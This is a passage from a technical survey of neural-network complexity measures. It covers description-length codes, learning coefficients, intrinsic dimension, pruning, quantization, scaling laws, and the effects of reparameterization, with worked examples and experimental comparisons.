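Both parts are needed. Minimizing only the second would favor a huge network that has memorized every label, while minimizing only the first would favor a model that treats all digits as equally likely, because describing it takes almost no bits. The second part is substantial even for a good network. If the network gives its top guess 90% probability, splits the rest equally among the other nine digits, and is right 90% of the time, the labels take an average of 0.79 bits each, or 47 kilobits in total.

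The length of the first part depends on how the sender writes down the weights. At the usual 32 bits per weight, a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits. Blier and Ollivier point out that this is about 200 times the number needed to send the CIFAR-10 labels with no model. Most of the bits used for the weights specify digits that hardly affect the predictions.

### The cost of a regular model

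A coin-toss example shows how much precision is worth sending. Suppose about half of 10,000 tosses came up heads, and the model has one parameter, the probability of heads. The sender rounds the best-fitting value to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid and sends that point's number. On a coarse grid this number is short, but the rounded value fits the tosses less well, so encoding the tosses takes more bits.

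| Grid spacing | Bits to name a grid point | Average extra bits for the tosses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 24.04 | 27.36 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.24 | 6.88 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.00 | 9.97 |

The best of the three spacings is 0.01, which is 1/√n. In general, an error of δ in a parameter lengthens the description of the data by an amount proportional to nδ². If the spacing shrinks like 1/√n, this extra length stays bounded as n grows. The number of grid points grows like √n, so specifying one takes ½ log n bits plus a constant. A regular model with D parameters therefore takes (D/2) log n bits plus a constant to describe, and quadrupling the data adds one bit per parameter.

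This is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, derived here as the length of a message. Grünwald and Roos show that several other codes have the same leading term for regular models. One is the Bayesian code, whose length is the free energy from the section on the learning coefficient.

Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam’s Razor in Deep Learning*, explain why the classical formula doesn't suit neural networks. The formula adds bits for every weight, and it contains another term that is hard to evaluate when the Fisher information matrix is not of full rank. For the fully connected MNIST network with 199,210 weights, (D/2) log₂ n is about 1.6 million bits, eight times as many as it takes to send the labels without a model.

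### A two-part code for singular models

Urdshals and colleagues construct a shorter code by placing the grid over the distributions that a model can express instead of over its parameters.

1. The sender and receiver agree on an architecture and a tolerance ε. They list finitely many of the model's distributions, so that every distribution the model can express is within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from one on the list.
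2. They give each listed distribution a code of length log(V_total/V(ε)). Here V_total is the volume of the whole parameter space, and V(ε) is the volume of the settings that come within ε of the listed distribution.
3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best, sends the code of the nearest one on the list, and then sends the data encoded with it.

The code length of a hypothesis, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of its share of parameter volume. A hypothesis that fills a thousandth of the parameter space takes about 10 bits to encode, and one that fills a billionth takes about 30. Distributions that many parameter settings produce therefore have short codes.

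The redundancy of a code is the number of bits it uses beyond what it would need if both sides already knew the true distribution. Here it is the sum of about λ log(1/ε) for naming the distribution, by the volume formula, and about nε for encoding the data with a distribution that is off by ε. This sum is smallest at ε = λ/n, so the best tolerance shrinks like 1/n. A much finer list would waste bits, because chance variation in the data already puts the best-fitting distribution at a divergence of about 1/n from the true one.

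With a tolerance proportional to 1/n, the redundancy is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows,

where m is the multiplicity. These are the same terms in λ and m as in the free energy formula. For a regular model, they reduce to (D/2) log n.

Kurumadani's three-parameter model of picking and tossing one of two coins shows the difference. For 10,000 repetitions, the regular formula gives 1.5 log₂ n = 19.9 bits. If the two coins have different biases and both get picked, λ is 1 and the leading term is 13.3 bits. If both coins are fair, λ is ¾ and the leading term is 10.0 bits, so the simpler truth takes fewer bits to describe with the same model.

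The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution exactly, that the data points are independent draws from it, and that all the model's probabilities stay above some fixed positive number. It also assumes a finite set of outcomes, a closed and bounded parameter space, and an analytic loss. Urdshals and colleagues say they assume finite outcomes only for convenience, but they call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, where each word depends on earlier ones. They suggest treating each stretch of text that fills a model's context window as one data point. It is also doubtful that a network can represent the true distribution of text exactly.

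The theorem proves that such a code exists, but nobody can write down the list of distributions for a large network. The bounded remainder can also be large in practice because it includes the widths of the valleys, which changed the free energy by thousands in the earlier example with 990 shallow directions.

### Intrinsic dimension as an upper bound

Training in a random subspace gives a usable code for the trained network. The sender needs to send only two random seeds and the d trained numbers, because the receiver can regenerate the starting point θ₀ and the random matrix P from the seeds. Li and colleagues therefore treat the intrinsic dimension, multiplied by the bits per number, as an upper bound on the description length of a solution. For the fully connected MNIST network, 750 numbers of 32 bits take 24 kilobits, or 3 kilobytes, compared with nearly 800 kilobytes for all 199,210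 weights.

This covers only the first part of a two-part code. Blier and Ollivier calculate 9.28 kilobits for LeNet's 290 numbers and note that the labels require additional bits. At 90% accuracy, the labels take about 47 kilobits by the earlier calculation, five times as much as the network. The total of about 56 kilobits is still much less than 199 kilobits.

Li and colleagues say they don't know how tight their bound is. One way to tighten it could be to store each number less precisely. If the loss within the subspace behaves like that of a regular model, each number needs only about ½ log₂ 60,000, or 8 bits, plus a constant.

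With random labels, the bound is very loose. Memorizing 90% of 50,000 random labels took 190,000 numbers, or 6.1 million bits at 32 bits each, whereas sending all the labels directly takes about 166,000 bits. Blier and Ollivier prove by counting that no code can do much better than sending them directly. There are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, so short programs can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible label sequences. The chance that any program saves more than 21 bits is below one in a million.

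This result also sets a lower bound on the description length of a network that memorizes random labels. Given a network that gets about 90% of the 50,000 random labels right, encoding the labels takes another 39 kilobits. Describing the network must therefore take at least about 127 kilobits under any encoding. The same architecture trained on the true labels had an intrinsic dimension of about 750, so 24 kilobits are enough to describe that network. The network trained on true labels thus has the shorter description, even though the exact description length of each is unknown.

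### Prequential codes

A prequential (short for "predictive sequential") code avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver agree on an architecture, a training algorithm and a random seed, then train identical networks as the labels arrive.

1. The sender encodes the first few labels with equal probabilities.
2. Both sides train a network on all the labels sent so far.
3. The sender encodes the next labels using this network's predictions, and the receiver decodes them with the same network.
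4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until no labels are left.

Encoding each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gave that label before training on it. For example, suppose we predict heads with probability (h + ½)/(m + 1) after h heads in m coin tosses. Four heads in a row then get probabilities ½, ¾, ⅚ and ⅞, so encoding them takes 1.87 bits in total instead of 4. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats the total code length as the information content of a dataset relative to a learning algorithm.

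Blier and Ollivier compared prequential codes with variational codes, an older method for neural networks. In a variational code, the sender chooses a probability distribution over the weights instead of exact values. The code length is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of this distribution from a prior, plus the average number of bits needed to encode the labels. The sender must still draw particular weights from the distribution, but can use other data to make the random choices. According to the bits-back argument, these data don't count towards the code length because the receiver recovers them afterwards.

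| Code | MNIST labels (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 199 | 166 |
| Random subspace, LeNet, 32 bits per number | 9.28, plus the labels | 92.8, plus the labels |
| Variational | 22.2 or 24.1 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |
| Prequential, switching between models | 4.05 | 34.6 |

The prequential code encodes the MNIST labels in 0.07 bits each, using a convolutional network that reaches 99.5% accuracy on test images. The paper gives two figures for the length of the variational code on MNIST, and the prequential code is less than a fifth as long by either figure.

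For regular models, theory predicts that the lengths of these codes have the same leading terms, so the gap surprised Blier and Ollivier, who leave its cause open. Their variational codes used Gaussian distributions with independent weights, which may be too crude, and training may not have found the best such distribution. The exact Bayesian code may also be longer than the prequential one.

Prequential codes are inefficient at the start, because a large network trained on very few examples can predict worse than chance. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted new labels better than chance after 1,000 examples, but its total code length didn't fall below that of a code giving every class equal probability until 5,000. Switching at each stage to whichever model predicts best avoids most of these extra early bits, which reduced the total from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits.

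The total length covers both the labels and the network. To isolate the network's share, Blier and Ollivier subtract the number of bits needed to encode the same labels with the final network. That number is never negative, so the network's share for MNIST can't exceed 4.10 kilobits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this share using a graph of prediction loss against the number of examples seen. The share is the area between the curve and the level at which the curve settles.

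The subtraction and the area give similar results if the final network does equally well on old and new examples, but not if it memorizes the old ones. With random labels, the average loss on new examples never falls below 3.32 bits, so the area is about zero. The loss on the memorized labels is about zero, so the subtraction gives the full number of bits needed to encode them. The area therefore measures what the network learned that helps with new examples, while the subtraction also includes what it memorized.

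### Estimating the volume of a basin

In the code for singular models, a distribution's share of parameter volume determines its code length. Scherlis and Belrose estimate this share directly for trained networks. They keep the tolerance fixed instead of letting it shrink with n, and use the bits-back argument to interpret minus the logarithm of the share as a description length.

The method starts at the trained weights and moves outward in many random directions. In each direction, a binary search finds the distance at which the predictions change by more than the tolerance. Multiplying the average of the D-th powers of these distances by a known constant gives the volume of the region.

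This average is hard to estimate because a few rare, very long directions contribute almost all of it. In the earlier example of a quadratic loss with ten eigenvalues of 100 and 990 of 0.001, nearly every random direction has a small component along the steep directions, which limits how far one can go. A typical direction reaches only about a thirtieth of the distance that would give the right volume. Over 1,000 dimensions, this makes the estimated volume too small by a factor of about 10 to the power of 1,475, which adds 4,900 bits to the description length.

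Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the bias. They get the curvature from running averages of squared gradients that common training algorithms already keep. This method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, so they treat higher estimates as more accurate. They don't know how close even their best estimates are to the true volume.

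Their estimate for Pythia 31M suggests how large the error may be. It is about 1.2 billion bits, or roughly 39 bits per weight, which is more than the 32 bits ordinarily used to store a weight. The estimated volume may be too small, or the distribution used to initialize the network may be a poor prior for weights that have moved far during training. The choice of tolerance matters much less, since making it ten times stricter adds about 1.7 bits per weight, or 4% of the total.

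The comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute numbers. As Pythia 31M trained, its estimated volume fell, so its description length rose. Scherlis and Belrose also trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, one of which was also trained to do badly on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network fitted the training data but generalized worse, and its estimated volume was smaller. The difference was visible even on training images where the two networks behaved alike. However, both volumes are probably underestimates, so part of the difference could come from the method.

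Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume of Pythia 31M shrank roughly like ε^(D/2) as they tightened the tolerance ε, as it would for a regular model. But estimates of λ for neural networks are normally far below D/2. They suggest their result differs because they measured changes in the predictions instead of the training loss, and because their Gaussian prior limits the volume of flat directions.

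### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal computer. Switching to another universal computer changes this length by at most a constant, the size of a program that simulates one computer on the other. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but the length of any lossless encoding of the dataset, plus the length of its decoder, gives an upper bound.

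The code lengths in this section exclude that program. To decode the 4.10 kilobits for MNIST, the receiver needs the definition of the network and the software that trains it. Even a very compact training script of 2 kilobytes would add 16 kilobits, about four times the length of the message. This fixed overhead matters less for larger datasets.

Every code here is therefore relative to an architecture, and prequential codes are also relative to a training algorithm. LeNet's count of 290 numbers for MNIST, for example, excludes the information about images built into its architecture. In the extreme case, someone could build all the labels into an architecture and then send them using no bits, so a fair comparison requires fixing the architecture before looking at the labels.

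*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that two-part and variational codes depend on a seemingly arbitrary choice of prior. It proves that for Transformer encoders, which use the same basic design as large language models, some priors make both kinds of code asymptotically optimal. But a short code is useful only if training can find the network it describes. For example, a short program can print the first million digits of π, but a network trained in the ordinary way to predict each next digit would do no better than chance. A prequential code based on that network would need about 3.3 million bits, the same as for random digits.

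## Pruning, quantization and subspace training as rival counts

Several methods of shrinking a trained network each give a count of what the network needs. Pruning deletes weights, quantization rounds them, and factorization replaces a large weight matrix with a product of thinner ones. The count is what remains when compression has raised the loss by a set tolerance, and it depends heavily on the method.

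### What each method keeps

| Method | What it keeps | What one has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | k of the D weights, with the rest at zero | How to rank the weights, and whether to retrain afterwards |
| Quantization | All D weights, at a few bits each | The range and spacing of the allowed values |
| Factorization | The r largest singular values of a matrix, with their directions | Which matrices to factorize, and r for each |
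| Subspace training | d trained numbers | The starting point and how to draw the directions |

For a fixed choice of k weights to keep, the possible pruned networks form a k-dimensional subspace. It passes through the origin, is spanned by k of the coordinate axes, and usually depends on an earlier training run. A random subspace passes through the starting point θ₀, lies at an angle to all the axes, and doesn't depend on the data. Quantized networks form a grid of separate points, so their complexity is measured in bits rather than dimensions.

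The counts can differ widely even for a single matrix. Suppose a compressed version must reproduce each of these 1,000 × 1,000 matrices exactly.

| Matrix | Weights to keep | Singular values to keep | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| All ones | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Random mix of 1 and −1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The bit count excludes the short list of allowed values. The first matrix is 1,000 times simpler than the second when measured by pruning, but 1,000 times more complex when measured by factorization. Factorization can even increase the storage a matrix needs. Storing r singular values and their directions for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix takes 2,001r numbers, so it saves space only if r is below 500.

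### The cost of a mask

A network pruned from 1,000,000 weights to 10,000 seems to need 10,000 numbers to describe it, but the description must also include the positions of those weights. The list of positions is called a mask, and specifying one takes log₂ N bits, where N is the number of possible masks. For k surviving weights out of D, this is roughly k log₂(eD/k) bits when k is much smaller than D.

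| Weights kept out of 1,000,000 | Bits for the mask | Bits per kept weight |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 469,000 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 81,000 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 1,470 | 14.7 |

At 32 bits per weight, the 10,000 values take 320,000 bits, and the mask adds about a quarter more. At 4 bits per weight, the values take 40,000 bits, about half as many as the mask. A random subspace needs no mask, because a seed generates its directions. The 401,000 bits needed for the pruned network's mask and 10,000 32-bit weights could instead hold about 12,500 subspace coordinates at the same precision.

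A regular pattern reduces the bits needed to store the mask but restricts which weights can survive. If exactly two of every four weights survive, each group has six possible patterns, so the mask takes 0.65 bits per original weight instead of 1. In *Compression Scaling Laws*, Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 100 million weights under several such rules. Its loss was 3.274 with two survivors in every four weights and 3.223 with 64 in every 128. The second figure is about the same as when any half of the weights in a matrix could survive.

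Quantization has a smaller hidden storage overhead. Groups of weights usually share a scale factor that converts the rounded values back to their original range. One 16-bit factor for every 64 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight, which is negligible at 8 bits but substantial at 1 bit. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) includes this overhead when it reports average precision.

### Lottery tickets and random subspaces

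A lottery ticket is a pruned network that can train to about the full network's accuracy. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin introduced the idea in 2019. Larsen and colleagues made tickets by training a network for two passes through the data, deleting its smallest weights, resetting the rest to their starting values, and training again. They compared these tickets with random subspaces and with what they call lottery subspaces, which use the main directions of an earlier training run.

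The lottery subspaces did best by far when there were very few dimensions. Tickets and random subspaces can be compared only up to 4,096 dimensions, the largest subspace the researchers tried. On CIFAR-10, 4,096 dimensions was 16% of the number of weights in the smallest network, 6% in the middle one and 1.5% in the 20-layer residual network. Within this range, tickets did no better than random subspaces of the same size, except for the smallest network on CIFAR-10. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the tickets generally gained nothing from the training run used to choose them. Measured in bits, tickets did worse than random subspaces, because a mask that selects 4,096 of 25,600 weights takes about 16,000 bits.

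However, the comparison covers only severe pruning, where tickets perform worst. Deleting nearly all the weights can remove a whole layer, which stops information from passing through the network. The tickets also came from a single round of pruning after a short training run, while the usual method alternates training and pruning several times. Tickets that keep a fifth or half of a large network's weights could still beat random subspaces of the same size.

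A lottery subspace needs 20 to 60 directions for full accuracy, but specifying those directions takes much more information than specifying a mask. Sending 60 directions for the residual network would take over 16 million numbers, 60 times as many as the network has weights. The receiver could avoid needing them only by repeating the original training run on the same data.

Training in a lottery subspace can also miss a solution that the subspace contains. Each larger subspace contained the smaller ones, so adding dimensions could not lower the best achievable accuracy. Measured accuracy still fell in several runs, which Larsen and colleagues attribute to the optimizer. Their main comparison therefore uses the best accuracy found in any subspace up to a given size.

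### Weights that matter and weights worth training

Pruning ranks weights by their importance to the network, but the most important weights aren't necessarily the best ones to train. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, studied "super weights", single weights whose deletion can ruin a language model. In OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.28 billion weights, setting two super weights to zero raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) from 13 to about 48,000.

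The researchers then trained different parts of the model on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with four possible answers each.

| What they trained | Trained numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% |
| The largest super weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| Random positions in the same type of layer | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| A low-rank update to that type of layer | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

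Training only the super weights reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, while training the same number of randomly chosen weights improved it. A count of weights therefore means little without the rule for choosing them. Size also does not reliably identify important weights, since setting the two largest candidates to zero had no measurable effect in five other language models.

A low-rank update adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, so a few trained numbers change all its weights together. Subramanian and colleagues argue that this coordination explains why low-rank updates work better than training separate weights, and why Morris and colleagues could succeed with only 13 numbers. The table is weak evidence for this, because the low-rank update had 320 times as many trained numbers as the random positions and each result comes from one run. Low-rank updates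 to the model's attention layers reached 66.88% in one experiment but averaged 62.90% over ten runs in another, below the result for the random positions.

The paper also argues geometrically that if fine-tuning takes place in a random low-dimensional subspace, k individual weights capture on average only a fraction k/D of it. For 8,192 weights in OLMo-1B, this is about six millionths. But this can't explain an advantage of low-rank directions over individual weights, because any fixed k-dimensional subspace captures the same fraction on average, whether or not it lines up with the axes. Random subspace training also doesn't have to capture any particular subspace, because it only has to reach some point in the low-loss region.

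Subramanian and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop causes the collapse. A very large weight produces large activations and gradients, which lead to large updates that make the weight's effect even less stable. This explanation is plausible, but they don't present it as proven.

### From λ to bits per weight

The volume formula for the local learning coefficient suggests how many bits each weight should need. Urdshals and colleagues derive the link as follows.

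1. Round every weight to a grid with spacing δ. The settings around one grid point form a cell whose volume is proportional to δ^D.
2. Rounding is safe if the cell around the solution lies inside the sublevel set. As a substitute for this condition, require only that the cell has no more volume than the set. Ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor, this means δ^D ≤ ε^λ.
3. The number of allowed values per weight is proportional to 1/δ, so each weight takes about log₂(1/δ) bits. Taking the coarsest grid that satisfies the condition gives

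bits per weight ≈ (λ/D) log₂(1/ε).

For a regular model, λ/D is ½, so a tolerance of 1/1,024 gives 5 bits per weight. If λ is D/100, the same tolerance gives 0.1 bits per weight.

The second step is the weak one, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still extend outside the sublevel set. Take the loss w₁², with w₂ free and both parameters between −1 and 1. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the sublevel set is a strip of length 2 and width 0.02, so its area is 0.04. A square cell with sides of 0.2 has the same area, but rounding to that grid can move w₁ from 0 to 0.1, which raises the loss by 0.01, or 100 times the tolerance.

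Ordinary rounding uses the same spacing in every direction, so it can't take advantage of the strip's length. For a quadratic loss, its effect depends on the sum of the curvatures. If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly between −δ/2 and δ/2, each has a variance of δ²/12, and the average rise in loss is

(δ²/24) Σ h_i.

For the loss with ten eigenvalues of 100 and 990 of 0.001, a tolerance of 0.5 allows a spacing of about 0.11. Setting the 990 small eigenvalues to zero would greatly lower λ but leave the spacing at 0.11. Benefiting from the lower λ requires a code that describes many weights jointly, such as the two-part code for singular models.

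The constants that the derivation omits can also be larger than the term it keeps. For the loss |w|² with a million weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives half a bit per weight. The rounding calculation gives a spacing of about 1/400, which requires nearly 9 bits for a weight with a range of 1. The formula describes how the number of bits grows as the tolerance tightens, but it can be far off at any one tolerance.

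### The Pythia experiments

Urdshals and colleagues tested the link on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved at various points between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. For each saved model, they estimated λ by sampling and measured how much compression it took to raise the loss by 0.5. In the usual natural-log units, a rise of 0.5 means the model's typical probability for the correct next token falls by about 39%.

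The quantization procedure clips a model's weights to a range from −m to m and rounds them to an evenly spaced grid, with m chosen to keep the loss as low as possible. The critical n_q is the smallest number of grid intervals that stays within the tolerance, so a higher n_q means a less compressible model.

| Compression or disturbance | Result as estimated λ rises |
|---|---|
| Rounding with the best m | Critical n_q rises, with R² of at least 0.98 on selected checkpoints |
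| Rounding with m set to the largest weight | Critical n_q rises, but straight lines fit less well |
| Factorization | The share of parameters needed mostly rises, but levels off late in training for the largest model |
| Random noise in proportion to each weight | The tolerated noise mostly falls |
| Random noise of equal size for all weights | No simple pattern |
| Deleting attention heads | Loss curves too uneven to compare with λ |

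R² is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. The factorization test covered only some layers. In the small models, the untouched word-embedding matrices hold most of the parameters, so the share of parameters left after compression always stays close to 1. In the pruning test, the researchers deleted random attention heads, the parts of the model that pass information between words, and retrained the rest for 1,000 steps. Choosing heads at random may explain some of the unevenness.

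The close fit in the quantization result doesn't show that λ determines compressibility. λ and critical n_q both rise during training, and plotting critical n_q against the training step gives curves of a similar shape, so any other quantity that rises steadily could fit about as well. The researchers also left some checkpoints out of the fits, so an R² of 0.98 describes only the stretches of training where the relationship was close to linear.

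It is also unclear which relationship the fits support. The formula makes the number of bits, log₂ n_q, linear in λ, so n_q should grow exponentially with λ. The paper's introduction describes a linear relationship with compressibility in bits, but its results section describes one with n_q and presents it as the formula's prediction. A high R² can't show which relationship is correct, because if n_q rises linearly to three times its starting value, a straight line fitted to log₂ n_q still has an R² of about 0.98.

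The absolute numbers don't fit the formula. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/D bits per weight. The estimates of λ were in the hundreds, for models with millions to billions of weights. An estimate of 500 would mean 500 bits for the entire model, far too few for any ordinary rounding method. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may be much too low, but even the largest possible λ, which is D/2 for a regular model, would give only half a bit per weight.

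Research on quantization gives another reason to expect n_q to rise. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models and found that rounding the weights afterwards does more damage the longer a model has trained. They model the extra loss as proportional to

(T^0.51 / D^0.34) · e^(−b/0.59),

where T is the number of training tokens and b is the number of bits per weight. Under this law, 45 times as much training, the difference between steps 2,000 and 90,000, requires about 1.1 more bits for the same damage. This would make n_q about 2.2 times as large without any reference to λ. The constants come from other models, so the figure is only a rough guide.

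Kumar and colleagues speculate that the loss becomes more sharply curved during training, which would make rounding more harmful. Rising curvature could also raise the estimates of λ. For a quadratic loss, the estimate under the sampling settings that Urdshals and colleagues used would be half the effective dimensionality at a cut-off of 10, and effective dimensionality increases with curvature.

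A better test would use a network whose complexity rises and then falls as training continues. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) describes such a case in networks that first memorize their training examples and only later generalize. Its compression-based complexity measure rose during memorization and fell during generalization. If estimates of λ and critical n_q both started to fall at the same point, training time alone could not explain the match.

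### Effective parameters in scaling laws

Scaling laws predict a language model's loss from its number of parameters, D, and the amount of training text. Several research groups include compression in these laws by replacing D with a smaller, effective number of parameters. This is the number of parameters an uncompressed network would need to reach the same loss with the same amount of text.

Kumar and colleagues use

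effective parameters = D(1 − e^(−b/γ)),

where b is the number of bits per weight during training and γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. Each additional bit helps less than the one before. With their fitted γ of 2.67, and leaving out a small offset, a weight counts as 0.95 of a parameter at 8 bits and 0.78 at 4 bits.

Frantar and colleagues instead fit a separate multiplier for each type of compression. They trained language models in compressed form from the start, so the weights could adapt to the compression. The storage figures below use 16 bits for each unrounded weight and include the mask but not scale factors.

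| Compression | Effective parameters per original weight | Storage in bits per original weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 16 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.923 | 4 |
| Weights rounded to 2 bits | 0.702 | 2 |
| Weights rounded to 1 bit | 0.466 | 1 |
| Half of the weights deleted | 0.871 | 9 |
| Three quarters of the weights deleted | 0.622 | 4.8 |

A billion 1-bit weights are thus equivalent to about 466 million ordinary ones, which would take over seven times as much storage. Pruning looks worse when model size is measured in bits rather than in number of weights. A model with three quarters of its weights deleted takes slightly more storage than one with all its weights rounded to 4 bits, but has only two thirds as many effective parameters.

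The multipliers depend on how the compressed model is trained. At 4 bits per weight, Frantar and colleagues get 0.923, while the formula by Kumar and colleagues gives 0.78. When activations are rounded as well as weights, Kumar and colleagues find that 7 to 8 bits make the best use of computing power, while Frantar and colleagues find that 4 bits may be best. *QuEST* (2025), which introduces another method of low-precision training, also puts the best precision at about 4 bits.

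Even within one set of experiments, the effect of low precision can be modeled as something other than a loss of parameters. Kumar and colleagues tested several formulas on models held out from the fitting. A formula in which low precision reduces the effective number of parameters had an R² of 0.82, and one in which it reduces the effective amount of training text had an R² of 0.74. A formula that reduces both separately had an R² of 0.84, with one more fitted constant. They chose the first because it is simpler and easier to interpret.

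An effective parameter count also measures something different from the critical n_q of a trained model. Frantar and colleagues assume that each multiplier is the same for every model size and amount of training data, so it describes a storage format and a training method rather than what a particular network has learned. It also may not be valid to multiply the multipliers for pruning and rounding together. If the two acted independently, deleting half of the weights and rounding the rest to 4 bits would give a multiplier of 0.871 × 0.923, or about 0.80. Frantar and colleagues didn't test such combinations, as *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) points out.

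## Which measures change when a network is reparameterized

Counts of what a network needs depend on the compression method, and many also depend on how the network is parameterized. A measure that describes a function should have the same value for every parameterization of that function, because otherwise it partly describes the parameterization. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026), which covers measures of a network's activations, notes that earlier work treats the changes a measure ignores as part of that measure's scientific meaning.

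*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes two ways the weights can change while the network's function stays the same. A symmetry moves the network to another point in the same parameter space. A reparameterization keeps the network at the same point but describes the whole space in new coordinates, like a map redrawn in miles instead of kilometers.

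### Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used a symmetry of ReLU networks to challenge the idea that networks generalize well because their weights are at flat minima. Multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing the next by it leaves the function unchanged but can change the curvature of the loss without limit.

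The smallest example is a network with two positive weights, a and b, that computes b · ReLU(ax). With one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, the squared error is (ab − 1)², so every setting with ab = 1 is a solution. At these solutions, the Hessian eigenvalues are 2(a² + b²) and 0.

| a | b | Larger eigenvalue | N_eff at z = 10 | Hessian rank | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
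| 10 | 0.1 | 200 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 20,000 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

All three networks give the same output for every input, so they generalize equally well.

In deeper networks, rescaling can increase the curvature in many directions at once. Dinh and colleagues prove that if the Hessian has rank r, rescaling can raise at least r − k eigenvalues above any chosen value, where k is the number of weights in the smallest layer. In the fully connected MNIST network, the smallest layer is the last, with 2,010 of the 199,210 weights. If this network's Hessian had a rank of 10,000, rescaling could raise at least 7,990 eigenvalues above any chosen value, and N_eff would rise to at least about 7,990.

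The volume of the whole low-loss region can be infinite, which makes it a poor measure of flatness. In the example, this region is a band around the curve ab = 1. Its area between a = 1 and a = A is 2√ε · log A, which grows without limit as A increases. Dinh and colleagues prove that for any ReLU network with one hidden layer, the region around every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers has infinite volume, so all such minima are equally flat by this definition. The local learning coefficient avoids this problem by using only the volume inside a small ball. Scherlis and Belrose avoid it by weighting the volume with a Gaussian prior.

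The example proves that sharp versions of good networks exist, but training may never reach them. For the loss (ab − 1)², gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant. If a and b start about equal, they also end about equal, so training can't reach a = 100 and b = 0.01.

*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that the same rescaling also changes the gradient, so the objection would count equally against training by gradient descent. This is a fair reply when the question is how training behaves, since training depends on the coordinates. The objection still holds against curvature as a measure of the function, which the rescaling leaves unchanged.

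### Smooth changes of coordinates

Suppose the old weights w are a smooth function of new weights u, with a smooth inverse. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of w with respect to u. By the chain rule, the Hessian H becomes JᵀHJ plus a term that contains the gradient of the loss. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so only JᵀHJ remains. Since J is invertible, the Hessian's rank stays the same, but its eigenvalues generally change.

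Away from a minimum, even the rank of the Hessian can change. The loss L = w has a second derivative of 0 everywhere, but substituting w = eᵘ gives L = eᵘ, whose second derivative is never 0. The Hessian rank of a network that has not finished training therefore depends on the coordinates.

The quadratic loss has ten eigenvalues of 100 and 990 of 0.001, but a change of units can make them all nearly equal. Substituting w = 316u for each shallow parameter w multiplies its curvature by about 100,000, which raises the 990 small eigenvalues to about 100. The last row of the table uses the earlier tolerance of 0.5 and the same starting point, 10 units from the minimum in the old coordinates, with the displacement spread evenly.

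| Measure | Old units | New units |
|---|---|---|
| Codimension | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hessian rank | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2λ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| N_eff at z = 10 | 9.2 | 909 |
| Random directions needed | About 12 | About 990 |

**Learning coefficient.** λ stays the same, as in the proof of the agreement theorem, and so does the multiplicity m. Lau and colleagues stress that this holds only in the limit of small tolerance ε, since the volume at any fixed ε does change.

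**Intrinsic dimension.** Almost all of the initial loss comes from errors in the ten steep parameters. In the old units, a random direction can correct some of these errors because the loss barely rises when the shallow parameters move too. In the new units, moving the shallow parameters raises the loss just as much as moving the steep ones, so random directions introduce new errors as they correct old ones, until nearly 1,000 directions are available. The choice of coordinates can also make a problem look too easy. Someone who already knew the solution could stretch the axis that points towards it until almost every random line led there, which would reduce the intrinsic dimension to 1.

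A linear change of coordinates has the same effect as drawing the directions from a different distribution. Cheng and colleagues halved the number of directions their convolutional network needed by changing the distribution.

Rotating the coordinates doesn't change N_eff or intrinsic dimension, because it preserves eigenvalues and distances, and Gaussian random directions favor no axis. Rotation can change counts from pruning, however. For example, rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has no zero weight to delete. Layer rescaling also affects pruning by size, because it can make every weight in one layer smaller than every weight in the next.

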